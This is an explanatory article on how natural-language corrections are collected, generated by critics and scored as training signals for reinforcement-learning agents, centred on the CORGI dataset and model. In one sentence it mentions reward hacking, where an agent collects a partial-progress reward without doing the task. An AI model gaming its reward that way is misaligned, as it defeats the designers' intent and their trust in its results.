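# Natural-language corrections for reinforcement-learning agents: how they are collected, generated, judged and turned into training signals

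## What a language correction is and where it enters learning

A language correction is a sentence that tells a learner how to change what it has just done, such as "move a little left" or "you skipped the second step". In machine learning, the learner is an agent, which may be a program that controls a game character or robot arm, or a language model that answers questions. Most agents learn from numerical scores or recordings of experts. A correction instead comments on one particular attempt in ordinary words, but standard learning algorithms have no way to connect those words to what the agent did. Researchers use the term "grounding" for linking the words to particular objects, actions or moments in the attempt.

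### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), a simulated gripper must push a red block until it lies to the right of a pink one. Two other movable blocks lie nearby, and five fixed ones get in the way. At every time step, the agent observes a state (here, the positions of the gripper and the blocks) and chooses an action (here, a push in some direction). Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

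In reinforcement learning the agent also receives a reward, a number for each step. Added up over a trajectory τ, the rewards make the return:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The symbols s and a stand for states and actions, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to raise its expected return. The simplest reward for the gripper is 1 if the red block ends in the right place and 0 otherwise. But an untrained gripper will almost never earn the 1, and a long run of zeros gives it no information about how to improve. Designers can reward partial progress instead, but the agent may then find a way to collect the reward without doing the task, a problem that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) discusses as reward hacking.

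In imitation learning, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. It trains to choose the action the expert chose in each recorded state. The weakness of these demonstrations is that they cover only the states the expert reached. If the expert pushes the red block straight to its place, for example, the agent has no example of what to do when the block slides behind the pink one.

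Preference labels require less of the teacher, who watches two trajectories and marks the better one. Researchers usually use these labels to train a reward model, a learned function that scores trajectories and replaces a hand-written reward. They assume that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), where R is the reward model's score. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A scores one point higher. The agent then trains on these scores as if they were the real reward. This is the most common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which played a large part in making language models do what people want.

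### What counts as a correction

"Move the red block close to the pink block" is an instruction because it states the task before any attempt. It is ambiguous, since "close to" does not specify a side. Suppose the gripper leaves the red block to the left of the pink one. "Further right, past the pink block" is then a correction, because it concerns this attempt and contains a change to make. "Bad" is blame, and the agent can learn from it how good the attempt was but not how to fix it. "You left the red block on the left" describes what happened, and a listener who knows the goal can infer the fix.

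A single sentence can fit more than one of these categories. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, Ling and Fidler (2017) asked people to comment on machine-written captions. One comment read, "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat." This is grammatically a description, but it works as a complete correction because it contains both the wrong word and the right one.

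People seem to volunteer corrections rarely, so a researcher who wants them probably has to ask. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and the other, who alone could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages after every round. Praise or blame appeared in 63% of rounds, and statements about the shapes ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%. Only 6% contained the nearest thing to a correction, a command given in retrospect such as "Top left would have been better", which the researchers call imperative feedback. This is partly due to the game, because the person sending messages knew about values and not about movements, and one remark on yellow shapes was useful in every later round.

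The literature uses the terms "descriptive feedback" and "correction" inconsistently. Sumers and colleagues define descriptive feedback as information on how the learner should modify its behaviour, but their method treats it as a statement about features of the task, such as colour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it more strictly: descriptive feedback assigns value to features in general and should not concern a single trajectory. By that definition, a correction is not descriptive feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" for an improved trajectory that a person supplies after the agent's attempt, without any language.

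### Kinds of correction

Corrections differ in content, and each kind requires different grounding. Directional corrections ("Move a lot down right") need only a shared frame of reference, while relational ones ("Move closer to the pink block") require the agent to find the pink block first. Others identify the object to handle ("Touch the red block") or give the next subgoal. In Co-Reyes and colleagues' second task, for example, an agent carries objects between rooms, and the correction is the first step it failed to complete, such as entering the blue room.

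Another kind of correction specifies size and timing. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, use a language model to break "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into an axis, a direction, a rough size and a time window. Words like "more" don't specify an exact distance, so someone must decide what they mean for a given robot. Timing words are also common in coaching people. Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh (2023), in *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks*, give the example "brake sooner", though their system taught people, not agents.

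A correction's content has to match the fault. For example, "a little more to the right" doesn't help a robot that has picked up the wrong block. Kwon and colleagues labelled the failures of two vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a sentence and output robot movements. The robot reached the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move in only 22 to 23% of the failing instructions.

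The timing of a correction also matters. A teacher who speaks during the attempt can rescue it. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024), in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, describe a robot system in which one level of the policy generates instructions for a lower level that moves the arm, and a person can give spoken corrections as the robot works. But then nobody sees how the attempt would have ended without the correction. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about people who take over the controls, since the uncorrected trajectory can then only be estimated. A correction given afterwards is based on the whole trajectory, but the agent must work out which moment it refers to unless the teacher includes the time, as in Kwon and colleagues' example.

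### What each signal carries, and what it costs

In the red block example, the block ended up on the wrong side of the pink one, so the agent gets a reward of 0. It would get the same reward if the gripper had never moved or had pushed a different block. The correction "Further right, past the pink block" rules out most of these possibilities but does not specify how hard to push or which route to take. A demonstration specifies every action. If there are four possible pushes at each of 50 steps, for example, it fixes 50 choices and carries up to 100 bits of information, compared with one bit for the reward. Much of this information is unnecessary, because many other routes would have worked, and a single demonstration does not show which choices mattered.

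Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place text between a score and a complete demonstration, both in how much information it carries and in how much effort it takes to provide. This ordering is plausible in general, but it depends on the task. In the rooms task of Co-Reyes and colleagues, an agent that received five yes/no remarks such as "you are in the wrong room" completed 9% of its subgoals, against 82% for one that received five corrections with the next subgoal. In the block-pushing task, however, a version that received the attempt's total reward instead of a sentence did reasonably well. That total is a graded number, so it carries more information than a yes/no remark. Words seem to add less when a number already tracks how close the agent came.

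| Signal | What the agent can learn from it | What the teacher must do |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit reward | Whether the attempt succeeded | Recognise success, or write a program that does |
| Preference label | Which of two attempts was better | Watch both and choose |
| Correction | What to change, and sometimes where or when | Watch, find the fault and put the remedy into words |
| Full demonstration | One complete way to do the task | Perform the task well |

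Demonstrations, preference labels and corrections place different kinds of demands on the teacher, which are hard to combine into a single measure of effort. Someone who cannot operate a gripper to demonstrate a task can still see that the block is on the wrong side. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, and that an agent trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator. Preference labels are quick to give, but each carries so little information that a reward model trained on them can credit the wrong cause. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard pairwise comparison as a very limited channel and argue for a wider range of feedback. Corrections take some thought to write. On a real robot, Kwon and colleagues needed 40 to 80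 seconds to write each one, and then reused it on all ten attempts in a run. Sometimes nobody has to write the text, because compilers and failed software tests already produce error messages.

Corrections have another advantage over demonstrations recorded in advance because they address states the agent actually reached, including ones no expert would have reached.

### Four places where a correction can enter

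When someone tells a gripper "further right," the correction can be used in four places. The choice largely determines whether the correction still affects the gripper's behavior the next day.

| Where it enters | What happens to "further right" | Example | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | The policy reads the sentence along with the state and chooses its pushes accordingly | Co-Reyes and colleagues | Nothing, once the sentence leaves the input |
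| Direct change to actions | A program converts it into a rightward offset and adds that to the policy's pushes | Kwon and colleagues | An offset to replay; the policy stays as it was |
| Reward | It becomes a score that favours outcomes further right, and the agent acts to raise the score | Sumers and colleagues | The reward estimate, and any policy trained on it |
| Material for retraining | The agent tries again with the sentence in view, and the better attempt becomes training data | Song and colleagues | New weights, which act without the sentence |

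A policy that takes corrections as input has already learned how to follow them, and it keeps that skill but not the content of any particular correction. When a correction changes the actions directly, the policy lacks even that skill. Kwon and colleagues state that nothing is learned, so every new task or change of setting needs a new sentence.

A model can use a correction to revise an answer without learning to give better first answers. Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train language models over two turns, in which the model answered, received a critique and then revised its answer. The models became better at revising, but their first answers hardly improved. The training objective was the sum of the rewards from both turns, which a model can raise by revising well. Training the model to apply the content of the critique to its first attempt requires a separate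 objective.

### From translated advice to verbal reinforcement learning

Early systems took advice in a formal language, which avoided the problem of understanding English. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), an observer watched the agent and wrote suggestions in a simple programming language. The system inserted these suggestions into the network that estimated the value of the agent's actions, and reinforcement learning then refined them.

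Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, worked on the missing translation step for simulated robot soccer. They paired 500 statements in a formal coaching language with English versions and trained a parser on the pairs. The parser translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly. The learning trials used four rules already written in the formal language. When a rule applied, the system raised or lowered the value of the action concerned by 2.0, and the agent could "unlearn" poor advice by adjusting its own estimate in the opposite direction. The advice applied to the whole game, which made it closer to a standing instruction than to a correction of one attempt.

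In 2017, Ling and Fidler had crowdworkers write freely about specific mistakes in a model's captions, and a neural network turned their sentences into reward. A year later, Co-Reyes and colleagues used meta-learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Their agent learned for itself what corrections mean for its movements, but a script with a hand-designed grammar, rather than people, generated the corrections.

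Large language models removed much of the translation problem because they can take a critique as written. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that scalar rewards leave most of the information in critiques unused. Their method combines outside critiques with a model's other attempts at the same problem, uses them to produce improved answers, and feeds those answers back into training where rewards are rare.

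The field now has a name and a survey. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, count several hundred papers on language feedback and related topics, up from a handful in early 2020. They sort methods by when language takes effect and what it modifies:

- As a grounding signal, language defines the task before the agent acts: its goals, states, actions and rewards.
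- As deliberative feedback, it steers the agent's reasoning or output during use and leaves the weights alone.
- As a learning signal, it changes the weights through training.

The survey's example is a coding agent. A written bug report defines its goal, error messages guide its revisions, and it is later retrained on its stored successes and failures. The same error message can therefore have a temporary or lasting effect, depending on when the agent uses it. The survey also ranks training methods by how much of the wording they preserve, from those that keep the full critique to those that reduce a judgement to a single number.

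The scheme suits language models better than robots. A correction added to the policy's input counts as deliberative feedback, and one used for retraining counts as a learning signal. Rewards are split between two categories, since the survey treats language that a model turns into reward code as part of defining the task. An offset added to a gripper's pushes has no obvious category, because it neither defines the task nor enters the policy's reasoning. Tayal and colleagues concede that their categories are a perspective rather than a strict partition. They say feedback quality is what most limits performance, and they expect the main difficulty to shift from generating feedback to verifying it.

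## Collecting corrections from crowdworkers

To train or test an agent on language corrections, researchers need corrections that are each tied to an attempt that went wrong. Srivastava and colleagues used the best-known collection to train CORGI, a model that writes corrections. They built CORGI to teach people rather than agents, and tested it on human learners who drew characters on a screen. Collecting corrections for agents still involves much the same choices.

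### How the CORGI collection worked

Srivastava and colleagues begin by defining the best possible correction. A student's attempt has trajectory τ_S and an expert's has trajectory τ_E, and a loss L measures the gap between two trajectories. After reading a correction u, the student tries again and produces τ_S′(u). The best u makes this difference as low as possible:

L(τ_S′(u), τ_E) − L(τ_S, τ_E)

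Nobody can calculate in advance how much a correction will help, because that would require a model of how reading it changes the way a person moves. The researchers instead paid people to write corrections and treated these as examples of good ones. The dataset therefore records what workers thought would help, which may differ from what does help.

| Task | Expert trajectory | Student trajectories |
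|---|---|---|
| Drawing ten characters from Arabic, Burmese, Japanese, Bengali and the invented alphabet of the TV series *Futurama* | One drawing per character from a public handwriting dataset | Five other drawings per character |
| Parking a simulated car, plane or bike | The driving of a hand-coded program | 20 per vehicle, including altered versions of the expert's driving and half-trained agents |
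| Moving the body: walking, jumping, throwing, waving, jumping jacks | One recording per activity from a public motion dataset | 15 other recordings per activity |

In the drawing and movement tasks, the researchers labeled recordings of people as "expert" or "student", and the two groups may differ in style as much as in skill. Only the parking task included reinforcement-learning agents, whose training the researchers stopped early so that they would fail in varied ways.

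The researchers recruited workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each worker saw a student's trajectory beside the expert's and typed a short piece of feedback in their own words. The instructions told workers to choose the most important improvement if there were several, and not to refer to the expert's demonstration. Workers were paid $14 an hour and wrote 10 corrections each, for a total of 2,023 corrections. If the table's numbers are complete, there were 185 student trajectories, so each received about 11 corrections on average.

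The corrections varied in quality. Some workers described shapes ("go towards making an infinity shape rather than a venn diagram"), some gave the order of actions ("after second bend draw towards left not down"), and others added encouragement ("more vertical but good effort"). "Right hand down, route south" is hard to follow even for a person. One worker wrote only "well done, perfect!", which is praise rather than a correction. Some corrections contained typing errors ("turner slightly later"), though a language model later produced cleaner paraphrases for training.

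### Whose mistakes the workers see

The main limitation of the CORGI data for teaching agents is that most of the attempts came from people or from altered expert driving. A person copying an unfamiliar letter is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a neural network stopped early in training.

Newer robot datasets can have a similar gap. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) describes 5,202 attempts on a real two-armed robot, of which 4,545 failed, annotated with diagnoses of the failures and ways to correct them. People operating the robot remotely produced 4,995 of the attempts, and a trained VLA policy produced the other 207 (4%). Remote operation is a practical way to gather thousands of failures, but a policy may fail for reasons that a person would not, such as mistaking one object for another.

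Alternatively, people can watch the agent itself. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a robot tried to stand a cup upright on a table and a box upright on a shelf. A model checked camera images after each subgoal. When it detected a failure, a participant who had watched the attempt typed a correction, such as "grasp the cup from the top", and the system used it to rewrite its policy. Every correction collected this way addresses a mistake the agent made. But someone has to be there while the robot works, whereas CORGI's workers could comment on stored recordings at any time.

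### Showing the expert but not mentioning it

A worker who can't read Burmese can't tell which curve of a Burmese letter is wrong without seeing the expert's version. Showing it also gives all workers the same standard. But a worker who sees both versions will be tempted to write "make it more like the other one". Srivastava and colleagues ruled out such corrections because they wanted wording that would carry over to new attempts and new tasks. These corrections would also have been useless in their later teaching test, where the human learners could not see the expert's drawing.

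Showing workers similar examples for comparison can also lead them to leave out details. For *PoseScript* (2022), a collection of descriptions of human body poses, workers at first saw the pose they had to describe together with several similar ones. Some wrote only enough to tell it apart from the others. The researchers then split the task in two, so that workers described the pose before they saw the similar ones.

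For *PoseFix*, Delmas, Weinzaepfel and colleagues (2023) collected sentences that tell a person how to get from one pose to another, and they found that the choice of pairs mattered. If the two poses are very different, a worker can more easily ignore the starting pose and describe the target from scratch. If they are nearly identical, the worker writes only something like "raise your right hand". The researchers picked each starting pose from the 100 most similar to the target and required at least 15 small differences between the two.

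Professional coaches are likely to notice faults that crowdworkers miss, but they are scarce. *CoachMe* (Yeh, Su and colleagues, 2025) collected instructions from one figure skating coach, who annotated 217 videos, and three boxing coaches, who annotated 204. *AIDE* (Ito, 2026) describes ExpertAF, a dataset of sports videos in which the feedback began as coaches' spoken comments. Software transcribed the comments, and a language model sorted them into a one-sentence summary and lists of the body parts that did well or badly.

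### Short or detailed, free text or templates

CORGI's workers had to keep their corrections brief and avoid naming objects specific to the task. "Turn slightly later" makes sense for a car, a plane or a bike, but "wider grip on the handle-bars" makes sense only for the bike. Avoiding such references makes corrections less precise, and Srivastava and colleagues list their absence among CORGI's limitations.

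*FixMyPose* (Kim, Zala and colleagues, 2021) collected corrections to the poses of animated characters in furnished rooms. Workers were told to mention the furniture, and one wrote, "your left palm should be facing towards the chair." The chair makes the direction precise, but the correction can't be reused in a room without one. The descriptions average 49 words, and in a sample of 50, about half used an object to give a direction.

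Corrections in CORGI's style, which don't name objects, can be enough for an agent that only adjusts its steering. An agent that handles objects needs corrections that name them, because otherwise it gets no practice at linking those names to the objects.

The choice between free text and templates depends partly on how much effort each takes. Delmas and colleagues collected 6,157 corrections from people and used a program to generate another 135,000 in under 15 minutes. The program measured how the joints differed between two poses and filled in templates to produce sentences such as "bend your left elbow".

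The human corrections differ from the program's measurements in ways that templates don't directly capture. In a sample of 104, a quarter left out which side of the body was meant, as in "Place your left toes on the ground and extend your leg slightly", where the reader has to infer which leg. About 5% used a comparison, such as "like you're about to clap your hands". Workers also left out changes that follow from others, such as how the arms move when the back straightens. An agent trained only on templates wouldn't encounter any of this until a real person spoke to it, so it seems sensible that Delmas and colleagues used the automatic sentences only for a first round of training.

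### Why workers name different faults

Most poor attempts have more than one flaw. A drawn letter can be too small, slanted and missing a hook. A worker who is allowed to mention only one of these has to decide which matters most, so two workers can give different corrections that are both right.

The three English descriptions that Kim and colleagues print for one pair of images differ in which changes they include. All three writers told the character to bend its legs and lower its arms, but only one told it to slide the right foot back a step, and only one other told it to tilt the head.

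Srivastava and colleagues found that workers varied more in how they phrased a correction than in which fault they chose. They still had to allow for differences in the faults when scoring CORGI's output, because a valid correction could look wrong when compared with a sentence about something else. Such disagreement should be kept rather than averaged away as noise. A fault nobody mentioned may also still be there, so an agent shouldn't conclude that its speed was fine just because no one commented on it.

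Asking workers to name more faults per answer reduces the problem. Delmas and colleagues required at least three changes and more than 10 words per answer, and their workers covered about four body parts on average. But a longer answer is harder to use as a training signal, because the agent must work out which part explains a later improvement.

### What a single expert hides

When a worker compares an attempt with one expert trajectory, every difference looks like a mistake. Suppose the expert drives forwards into a parking space and a student reverses neatly into it. The loss L is large because the two paths are far apart, even though the student has parked. One correction in the CORGI data reads "go forward gear not reverse". A reader can't tell from this sentence alone whether reversing was a mistake or just not what the expert did.

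Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that people can perform a task with either hand and that drawing the letter "I" from the bottom up may be as good as drawing it from the top down. But they defend using a limited set of experts. A therapist may want a patient to practise one particular movement, even if others would work. Good teachers also know the common mistakes in advance (a tennis coach expects beginners to hit the ball too low), and a model can learn these more easily from a limited set of experts.

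This defence works better for teaching people a fixed technique than for training agents. A robot's designer usually cares whether the cup ends up on the shelf, not which route the arm took. If the corrections push the robot towards one route, it may give up another that suits its body better.

The study included some variety in the parking task by using altered versions of the expert's driving. It is unclear how much variety workers saw for body movement, because the main text describes one expert recording per activity while the appendix mentions several.

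ExpertAF pairs each learner's video with five expert videos, but all five pairs share the same written feedback, so the extra experts add no new language. The feedback depends less on any single performance, but it can't describe how the learner differs from a particular expert. Ito argues that finding a matching expert for every new attempt is impractical, so AIDE uses experts only during training.

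### How feedback changes with the learner's skill

CORGI's workers compared separate recordings and did not follow a student's progress. People who teach the same learner for a while adapt their feedback to how well the learner is doing. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of ratings or physical guidance, so it applies to written corrections only indirectly.

Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, had 30 workers train a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The workers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Doing nothing was by far the most common response, and 26 of the 30 workers changed their strategy at least once. Feedback decreased over time in 70% of the 54 tasks that workers trained more than once. Most of the decreases came after the dog had reached its goal.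 Some workers may have been tired, but the timing suggests that they also gave less feedback because the dog no longer needed it.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, separated the two explanations by having everyone judge the same behaviour. Their virtual dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, depending on the group, it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe route. In the third round it took the detour for everyone. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50, and these are the average ratings for the first step of that third round:

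| What the dog did before | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ from each other. So people rewarded an improvement, but the experiment doesn't show that they judged a decline more harshly than a lack of progress. Wang's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, reports the same experiment and compares the effect to school grades, where a B pleases a student who used to get Cs and disappoints one who used to get A+.

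MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function, which compares an action with what the agent would normally achieve:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from s onward, and the advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always chooses the worst, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent nearly always chooses the best, V is about 3 and the middle action has an advantage of about −1. A teacher who rates actions by their advantage would therefore rate the middle action lower as the agent improves, and a system that uses ratings as a fixed reward would treat that change as inconsistency.

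A robot's skill also affects whether people correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put shapes into holes and to push it by hand if they thought it needed correcting. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the rest. People missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the weaker robot and 2.8% with the stronger one. In trials where the robot would have succeeded without help, they made unnecessary corrections 2.0% of the time with the weaker robot and 9.8% with the stronger one.

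The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. If so, people are more likely to let mistakes pass when they come from the robot that most needs corrections, and a learning system that treats silence as approval will learn to repeat those mistakes.

The content of written feedback also changes as the agent improves. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a language model trained on simulated negotiations first received comments on basic faults, such as dismissive language and repeatedly rejecting low offers. Later comments in the same scenario were about overcomplicated bonus schemes and the lack of a clear closing offer. A correction such as "further right" stays accurate after the agent improves, whereas a rating can become outdated if it was given relative to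 the agent's earlier performance. But corrections of a beginner agent's behavior will probably cover few of the mistakes that a better agent makes.

### A checklist for planning a collection

- Record attempts by the agent you want to train, at several stages of its training, and note the stage with each attempt. Go back for new corrections when its mistakes change.
- Decide whether workers need to see an expert. They probably don't for putting a cup on a table. For specialist skills, have someone qualified check the examples, as Yeh and colleagues did with videos from YouTube, and show more than one good method.
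- Fix the point of view. Delmas and colleagues defined left and right from the learner's side and showed each pose from several angles. They also banned distances so that the text would suit bodies of any size, but a robot may need them.
- Ask when the mistake happened. CORGI's corrections apply to the whole attempt, whereas Yeh and colleagues' skating coach marked where each error began and ended.
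- Get several corrections for each attempt and keep the ones that disagree. Include a "nothing to fix" button, so that praise doesn't end up among the corrections and an empty answer isn't ambiguous.
- Start small and check the writing. Delmas and colleagues released tiny batches, kept the best workers and reviewed about 15% of the text by hand. Kim and colleagues had three other workers rate each description from 1 to 4, and discarded it if two of them gave it less than 3.
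- Budget for checking as well as writing. Kim and colleagues paid 18 cents for about a minute's work, or roughly 11 dollars an hour before bonuses. At CORGI's hourly rate, 2,000 one-minute corrections would cost about 470 dollars, without platform fees or checks.
- Keep all corrections of the same attempt together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, a model can score well on attempts it has already seen. Remove duplicates too: Ito kept only one of the five ExpertAF pairs for each test video, because the copies would have inflated the count.

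## Generating corrections automatically and scoring the text

An agent may make thousands of attempts during training, far more than people can comment on, so researchers often have a program write the corrections. The program can be a script for one task, a model trained on example corrections, or a general language model prompted to find fault with an attempt. Recent papers call a model that writes such feedback a critic. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that estimates future reward.)

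### What the program has to know

| Source of the correction | What it must be given | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The task's subgoals or target, and the exact state of the simulator | Works only for the task its author had in mind |
| Trained generator | Example corrections to learn from and, in CORGI's case, an expert trajectory for every attempt | Unreliable on tasks unlike its examples |
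| Prompted critic | The task and the attempt, usually with a reference answer, a list of subgoals or a score | Can write fluent critiques that are wrong or no use |

A script can generate corrections by checking the state of the task against a list of requirements and producing the matching sentence, as in Co-Reyes and colleagues' experiments. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that reads from the simulator which subgoals a kitchen robot has completed and names the first unfinished one. A vision-language model that chose from the same list of subgoals using only camera images achieved 91% of the rule's benefit.

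Prompted critics often receive the answer too. The critic in *ExComm* (2026) gets a correct solution and checks the agent's intermediate results against it. The prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) contains the task, the attempt, the official score, and instructions to give one or two suggestions and no praise. The rule against praise would have excluded some of the remarks that CORGI's workers wrote.

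Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, measured how much this extra information matters. A language model criticised smaller models' attempts at airline and retail customer service, and the researchers trained the smaller models on its critiques. The critic normally saw the reference actions and the grading criteria. Withholding both lowered the three trained models' success rates by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Replacing the detailed prompt with a minimal one, while keeping the extra information, lowered them by only 2.7 points. So prompted critics probably work best on tasks where somebody has already written down what the agent should do.

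Without such help, a critic can fail completely. When Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a simple prompt and videos of a robot's failures, its corrections turned none of those failures into successes in up to 10 attempts.

### How CORGI generates a correction

Srivastava and colleagues built CORGI to teach human learners. Using a language model to comment on an agent's movements poses the same problem, because a trajectory is a long list of numbers and a language model takes words as input.

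Srivastava and colleagues trained CORGI to imitate corrections written by crowdworkers. Ideally, a generator would choose the correction that most reduces the gap between the student and the expert, but nobody can predict that reduction for every sentence the generator might write. Testing the sentences on real people wouldn't work either, because a person who has read one correction can't unread it before reading the next.

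CORGI produces a correction in four steps:

1. It pads the student's and the expert's trajectories to 600 time steps with 10 numbers each.
2. A trajectory encoder, which is a neural network with three layers, turns each trajectory into 20 vectors of 768 numbers. GPT-2, the language model that writes the correction, uses vectors of this size to represent tokens (words or parts of words).
3. CORGI builds a prompt from the word "student", the student's 20 vectors, the word "expert", the expert's 20 vectors and the word "correction:".
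4. GPT-2 continues the prompt with a sentence.

The 40 trajectory vectors don't stand for any real words. The encoder learns whatever vectors make GPT-2 likely to produce a suitable correction.

In training, the prompt is followed by a correction that a person wrote. If q is the whole sequence and qₜ is the token at position t, the loss is:

L(q) = −Σₜ log p(qₜ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when GPT-2 gives each token a high probability based on the tokens before it. Training changes only the encoder. The researchers froze GPT-2's 124 million weights so that it would keep its general knowledge of language, which might help with mistakes and tasks missing from the data. If the encoder's layers are fully connected, the sizes in the paper imply that it has more than 470 million weights, nearly four times as many as GPT-2. An encoder that large could easily memorise its training examples, because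 there are only about 2,000 human corrections, although the researchers stopped training early to limit this.

A larger language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was used to write three short paraphrases of each correction, so that the data covered more of the ways people phrase them. For "turner slightly later", it wrote "Make your turn a bit later", "Delay your turn a bit" and "Wait a moment before turning". This gave CORGI four wordings of each correction but no new faults.

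Paraphrases can also change the meaning. A person told to "wait a moment" will keep driving and turn later, but an agent might stop the car. Anyone using this method to train agents should check that the paraphrases still call for the same action.

### What the perplexity scores show

The first automatic test measured how well CORGI predicted human corrections of attempts it had not seen in training. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

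perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(qₜ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens scored. A perplexity of 145 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 145 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Srivastava and colleagues compared CORGI's normal score with its scores in two controls. In one, they replaced the student's trajectory with another student's. In the other, they replaced the human correction with a random one from the same task.

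| Test set | CORGI | Student swapped | Correction swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing, alphabets seen in training | 145 | 153 | 310 |
| Drawing, new alphabets | 246 | 256 | 249 |
| Steering, car and plane | 51 | 96 | 84 |
| Steering, bike (new) | 194 | 218 | 194 |
| Movement, activities seen in training | 33 | 35 | 47 |
| Movement, new activities | 109 | 111 | 123 |

The gaps are easier to interpret as differences in log-likelihood. For drawing, swapping the student lowers the log-likelihood per token by ln(153/145), or about 0.05, and swapping the correction lowers it by ln(310/145), or about 0.76. For an eight-token correction, this means the human sentence is about 1.5 times as likely with the right student as with the wrong one, and the matching correction is about 440 times as likely as a random one.

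For drawing, CORGI learned a lot about which corrections go with which character but little about the individual student. This is probably because the expert's drawing stays in the prompt when the student is swapped. That drawing shows which character the student was copying, and people may tend to make the same mistakes with a given character. CORGI's corrections of body movements also depend little on the student, since swapping the student worsens the score by only 0.06 per token.

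For steering, swapping the student worsens the score by 0.63, so CORGI clearly does use the individual attempt there. The steering data had four times as many student trajectories per vehicle as the drawing data had per character. A generator may need that many attempts at a single task to learn to distinguish one learner's mistakes from another's.

On new tasks, CORGI hardly does better than the control with random corrections. It scores 246 against the control's 249 on new alphabets, and both score 194 on the bike. CORGI still predicts the general wording of corrections for a drawing or a vehicle, but it almost completely fails to predict which correction fits. It does somewhat better than the control on the movement task, at 109 against 123. These results suggest that a generator trained on one robot's tasks may not produce reliable corrections for another's.

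The paraphrases lowered perplexity on every test set. The effect was by far the largest for the bike, where perplexity fell from 635 to 194. The random corrections also scored 194, so the paraphrases seem to have helped CORGI handle unfamiliar wording rather than choose the right correction.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest using perplexity to evaluate feedback from instructors, but this penalises unusual wording as well as bad advice. CORGI gave a poor score to "the shape at the top should be larger, marching the hook shape", a clumsy but usable correction.

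### Similarity to what people wrote

The second automatic test compared corrections generated by CORGI with human corrections of the same attempt. It used a version of BERTScore, which measures how close two sentences are in meaning by comparing a language model's vectors for their words. This version also allows for differences between the human corrections.

| Test set | CORGI | Random human correction | Correction of the most similar training attempt |
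|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing, alphabets seen in training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Drawing, new alphabets | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Steering, car and plane | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Steering, bike (new) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Movement, activities seen in training | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Movement, new activities | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

CORGI scores highest in every row, but for familiar alphabets and vehicles its lead over reusing a correction of a similar attempt is within the reported margins of error.

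The scores also seem to conflict with the perplexity results, since CORGI scores slightly higher on new alphabets than on familiar ones. This may be because it makes general remarks about size or straightness, which resemble something a worker wrote about almost any drawing. Such a remark would then score well even if the drawing had a more important fault.

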